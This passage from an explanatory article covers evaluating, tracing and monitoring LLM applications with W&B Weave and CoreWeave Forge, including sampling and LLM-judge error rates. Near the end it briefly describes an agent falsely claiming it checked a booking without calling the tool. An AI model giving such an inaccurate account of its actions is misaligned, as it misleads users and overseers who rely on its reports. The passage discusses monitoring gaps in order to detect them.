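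Anthropic's experience is better evidence that a team can start with very little. Its guide says developers get "surprisingly far" by testing manually, using their own product and relying on intuition. Claude Code itself began with quick feedback from employees and outside users, and formal evaluations came later. Normcore Tech's *Walking around the app* (2025) prioritizes daily checks of live outputs and treats offline evaluation, meaning tests on a prepared set before release, as a luxury. Early changes also tend to have large effects, which are easy to detect. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 50% to 80% takes only about 36 questions per version.

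Small improvements and new models are harder to judge this way. Anthropic says that teams without evaluations spend weeks testing a new model, while teams with them can upgrade in days. Anthropic sells models and benefits from quick upgrades, but its account matches the chief executive's experience. Starting informally is reasonable for a small product whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, but much harder to defend for an airline program that can issue refunds.

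Evaluations can miss a problem. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's prompt that limited the length of its replies. It had tested the change internally for several weeks and found no regressions in the evaluations it ran. While investigating users' complaints about quality, its engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The company doesn't say how many cases it used. To detect a fall from 80% to 77% reliably, a team would need about 1,500 shared questions, assuming the same correlation of 0.5, so a quick set would usually miss it. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the prompt, and releases riskier changes gradually.

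## How to trace and monitor an application in use

Once people start using an application, they ask questions that nobody thought to put in the evaluation set. Developers can read traces to find out what went wrong, and they can score real outputs as they come in, which is called online evaluation. W&B Weave is W&B's main product for both.

### Tracing one wrong answer

Suppose the airline's program answers questions by searching its policy documents. The airline refunds any ticket cancelled within 24 hours of booking, but the program tells a passenger who booked that morning that the fare is non-refundable. The reply is polite and fluent, and the software reports no error.

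To find the cause, the developers need a record of each step. In Weave, they put `@weave.op` above each Python function they want to record:

```python
@weave.op
def find_passages(search_terms):
    ...
```

Weights & Biases' *New articles*, a list of additions to its documentation, explains that this line traces individual functions. Weave saves each function's inputs and outputs every time it runs. For longer conversations, Weights & Biases' *Trace agents* describes a second method, which groups model calls and tool calls under each exchange with the user.

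The trace of the passenger's question might look like this:

| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `answer` (the whole run) | "I booked this morning. Can I cancel and get my money back?" | "Sorry, your fare is non-refundable." |
| `make_search_terms` | The passenger's question | "cancel ticket refund" |
| `find_passages` | "cancel ticket refund" | The rules for non-refundable fares |
| `write_reply` | The question and those rules | "Sorry, your fare is non-refundable." |

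The developer looks for the first step that received a good input and produced a bad output. In this case it is `make_search_terms`, which dropped the fact that the passenger had booked that morning, so the search never found the 24-hour rule. The last step, `write_reply`, followed the rules it received, and a better model there would probably have given the same answer. The developer can check this by giving `write_reply` the right passage by hand. If the reply is still wrong, there is a second fault.

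Weave makes some faults easy to see. According to Weights & Biases' *View agent activity*, it marks failed tool calls in red, charts how long each step took, and can list replies cut off at the model's length limit. None of this would help here because every step ran successfully, so someone who knows the refund policy has to read the trace.

The developer then clicks "Add to dataset" and chooses which messages to save. The saved reply is wrong, so someone has to write the correct answer before the case is useful in an evaluation set. After fixing the search terms, the developer reruns the whole set and compares the results with those from the old version.

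The saved question needs more than one run. If the old version got it wrong 20% of the time, it would pass a single run 80% of the time without any fix. Its chance of passing every run would drop below 5% only after 14 runs.

### From Prompts to Agent Lens

Other companies also offer tracing. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes a similar record of each step, which OpenAI's agent software makes by default. Weights & Biases entered this market on 20 April 2023 with W&B Prompts. *Introducing W&B Prompts* describes a timeline of each run's steps, a table of all runs, and a viewer for the settings and tools in a "chain" of prompts. The company also promised one-click access to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations (Weights & Biases, 2023). It announced Prompts again that August, when it reported a $50 million investment (Weights & Biases, 2023).

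Weave was originally the name of a different product. Weights & Biases (2023) launched it in June 2023 as a toolkit for exploring data and building small applications in notebooks. The company launched Production Monitoring at the same time, which recorded live data from models and helped teams investigate drift, where new inputs no longer resemble a model's training data.

W&B relaunched Weave in April 2024 as a tracing and evaluation tool for software developers working with LLMs. Weights & Biases (2024) recommended that developers "log everything", try many configurations, and evaluate them. It reasoned that developers can see only a model's inputs and outputs, so they have to learn by experiment. They could also draw cases for evaluation sets from the logs.

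When Weave became generally available that December, Weights & Biases offered ready-made LLM judges and ways to collect users' ratings, and promised guardrails and online evaluations for early 2025. A guardrail checks a message while the user is waiting and can trigger a safeguard, such as blocking the message. An online evaluation scores the trace separately, so it doesn't slow the application down. The company announced the public preview of online evaluations at Fully Connected 2025, according to its *How to iterate AI faster*.

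In May 2026, CoreWeave announced new Weave features for agents, including built-in signals. A signal is a label or rating that an LLM judge gives to live traffic, for example to show that a user seems frustrated. Weights & Biases describes an earlier version of signals with 13 presets but directs new users to the newer version, which is covered in the company's *Monitor your agents with signals* and is still in public preview.

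CoreWeave Forge followed on 30 September. *CoreWeave Forge speeds up the AI improvement loop* (Faye, 2026) describes a cycle of running an agent, observing it, curating the data, improving the agent and evaluating the result. Forge includes Agent Lens, a tool for inspecting what agents do. *CoreWeave Forge* (Czuprynski, 2026) reports the company's claim that Agent Lens also helps experts who don't write code, such as a machinist who can tell that an agent's instructions are foolish or destructive.

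It isn't clear whether Agent Lens replaces Weave. The October product menu on CoreWeave's page introducing Forge lists W&B's experiment tracker and, as a preview, Agent Lens, but not Weave. In June, however, SiliconANGLE's *CoreWeave debuts ARIA agent to automate AI research in Weights & Biases* (2026) called Weave CoreWeave's agent development platform, and in August W&B added a guide to evaluating agents with Weave. Agent Lens may be Weave's successor or partly a new name for it. The menu alone doesn't show that CoreWeave is retiring Weave, but a new customer should ask whether it is before building on Weave.

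### What Biewald said about the tools

Biewald demonstrated Prompts at a user meetup in London. VentureBeat's *Weights and Biases debuts LLMops tools to support prompt engineers* quotes him as saying that developers could "hopefully know if models are improving or degrading" as they changed their prompts. He also thought that every software developer, and maybe every person, could now be a machine-learning practitioner. This helps explain why W&B began selling to people who had never run an evaluation.

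The published abstracts of his Fully Connected keynotes give his topics but not his arguments. Before the 2023 conference, Weights & Biases said he would discuss the future of machine learning and its new uses, and Shawn Lewis would demonstrate two new products. In 2024 he spoke about the past, present and future of generative AI, according to Weights & Biases' *Enjoy all the Fully Connected 2024 San Francisco sessions*. Lewis again presented the tools. According to Weights & Biases' abstract for 2025, Biewald shared that keynote with CoreWeave's Chen Goldberg, talked about the growing complexity of agentic applications, and introduced updates to Weave.

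In the December 2024 release, Biewald said that W&B had spent a year building Weave around customers' difficulties in getting LLM applications into production, and had focused on making it easy to start using, with one line of code to trace every model call. The release's claims about guardrails and online evaluation are the company's and not part of his statement.

CoreWeave doesn't name Biewald among the 2026 keynote speakers. theCUBE listed him for the event, so he may have spoken there in another setting.

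### Does live monitoring replace testing?

In the April 2024 release, W&B compared evaluations to unit tests, the automatic checks programmers write for small pieces of code. By 2026 its emphasis had changed. W&B's *Observability and continuous improvement for production agents* opens with teams that tried to perfect their agents offline and then had failures in production that "no offline eval could catch". In its May release, CoreWeave called months of offline evaluation before launch "no longer viable". In the same release, Goldberg praised companies that "put agents in production first" and let them improve from experience.

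The change makes sense because no evaluation set will cover everything an agent might do. An agent that can choose any of five tools at each of six steps has 15,625 possible sequences of tool calls, not counting the different things users might say.

Even so, this mostly extends Biewald's advice. In 2024 he told teams to get a rough prototype to users early and use their feedback, and in 2025 he said they would never have complete test coverage. He never recommended months of testing in isolation, and W&B's 2024 routine already included logs from production. The claim that no offline evaluation could catch these failures is too strong, because a team can test for a failure once it knows about it. CoreWeave's *AI agents built on a foundation of reliability* recommends adding harmful cases from production to the evaluation set, and the 2026 Weave page still presents evaluations as the way to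 catch regressions before users see them.

Goldberg's "production first" approach goes further than Biewald, who treats evaluation as the foundation. The approach may suit an agent that recommends films, but an airline that took it would be using its passengers to discover which refunds its program gets wrong. CoreWeave also sells the computing power for scoring live traffic, so it gains when customers score more of it.

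Scott Clark, who runs the analytics company Distributional, also argues for looking beyond prepared tests. TWIML AI's *How to Find the Agent Failures Your Evals Miss with Scott Clark* (2026) summarises his "hierarchy of observability". Logging comes first, then monitoring for known problems, and then analysis to find unanticipated ones. His example of a failure that standard evaluations miss is a "lazy" tool-use hallucination, which presumably means something like an agent saying it has checked a booking when it never called the booking tool. If so, a test that scores only the final text would often pass the reply, especially if the agent guessed correctly, but the trace would contain no tool call.

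Clark finds such cases by turning each trace into a list of numbers, a "fingerprint", and grouping similar ones. A developer might then notice a group of traces where the reply mentions a booking but the application never looked one up. Ordinary code can then check every trace for the missing call. Grouping works best for failures that form a pattern, and a single strange refund could easily go unnoticed. Distributional sells this kind of analysis and sponsored the episode, so Clark's account is useful as a description of the method but is weak evidence of how often standard evaluations fail.

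### Where monitoring fails

Scoring every conversation is expensive, so Weave lets a team score only a sample. Suppose the airline's program answers 1,000 refund questions a day and gets two wrong, and the team scores 10% of the answers. The sample has a 19% chance of including at least one wrong answer on a given day and a 77% chance over a week. Weave still stores the unscored traces, so a developer can look them up if a passenger complains. But W&B also lets customers who run Weave on their own servers store only a share of the traces, and a developer can't look up the rest.

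The signals can also leave out important information. The earlier version scores a run as a whole, not the steps inside it. For the passenger who booked that morning, the judge would receive the question, the reply and the function's source code, but apparently not the passages the search had found. Even with those passages, a judge that didn't know about the 24-hour rule might approve the reply, because the reply agrees with them.

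An empty results page can also mean that the judge has stopped working. For signals that apply tags, the newer version shows only the conversations that matched a tag, so a broken judge can look the same as a day without problems. To tell the difference, somebody has to check the Traces page, where Weave marks the judge's own errors in red.

False alarms become a bigger problem when failures are rare. If two of a day's 1,000 answers are bad, the judge from the earlier example (80% of bad answers caught, 95% of good ones passed) will flag one or two bad answers and about 50 good ones, so only about 3% of its flags will be right. A team that tested the judge on a set full of known failures would have seen a much higher share of correct flags. The judge is more useful for noticing when answers suddenly get worse. If the number of bad answers rose from two to 50, the daily flags would rise from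 about 52 to 88, an increase far larger than the usual variation of about seven. A rise from two bad answers to ten would add only about six flags and probably go unnoticed.

The same judge would be much worse as a guardrail, because it would block about 50 good replies a day to stop one or two bad ones. W&B says the prompts behind its preset signals are "benchmarked", but its guide to them gives no error rates. The company said in the December 2024 release that LLM judges need human feedback as well.

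Preset signals detect problems that somebody has already named. User frustration is a sensible signal, but the passenger might believe the wrong answer and leave without showing any. A team can look for unexpected failures by reading random traces. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects 1% of conversations, they need to read about 300 conversations, and they must also recognise the failure when it appears.

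"Log everything" is also risky advice for a company that handles personal data. The airline's traces could contain names, booking numbers and a passenger's medical reason for cancelling. Weave's earlier signals put a run's inputs and outputs into the judge's prompt, along with any error details. The judge runs on CoreWeave's own service by default, so the data needn't go to another AI company. But saving a conversation to an evaluation set makes another copy, which a team might keep for years and overlook if the passenger asks for deletion. Developers can remove personal details before recording anything, although sometimes a removed detail will have caused the failure.

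### Do the tools make applications more reliable?

A trace would plausibly help a developer find a fault. One customer, Adam McCabe, says in a testimonial that the seller, Weights & Biases, chose to publish that Prompts showed which step had broken and why. CoreWeave's May 2026 release reports up to 40% lower costs and training about 1.4 times as fast, but these figures are for its reinforcement-learning service and don't measure how often customers' agents fail. The 2026 Weave page promises "exponentially compounding improvement in reliability" from coding agents that read live data and run evaluations by themselves, but it gives no measurements.

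The CTO Advisor found Forge's approach interesting but hadn't validated its time savings or effectiveness. The article also notes that the improvement loop observes and scores an agent but doesn't determine what the agent may do when a request arrives. A separate safeguard would still have to stop the airline's program from issuing a forbidden refund.

Forge also makes it harder to leave CoreWeave. A customer can take away the LoRA file from fine-tuning, but The CTO Advisor says the experiment history and evaluation sets that build up in Forge stay behind. If Biewald is right that what a team has learned is its most valuable asset, losing these records would hurt the customer most, so it would be wise to find out how to export them before relying on the service.
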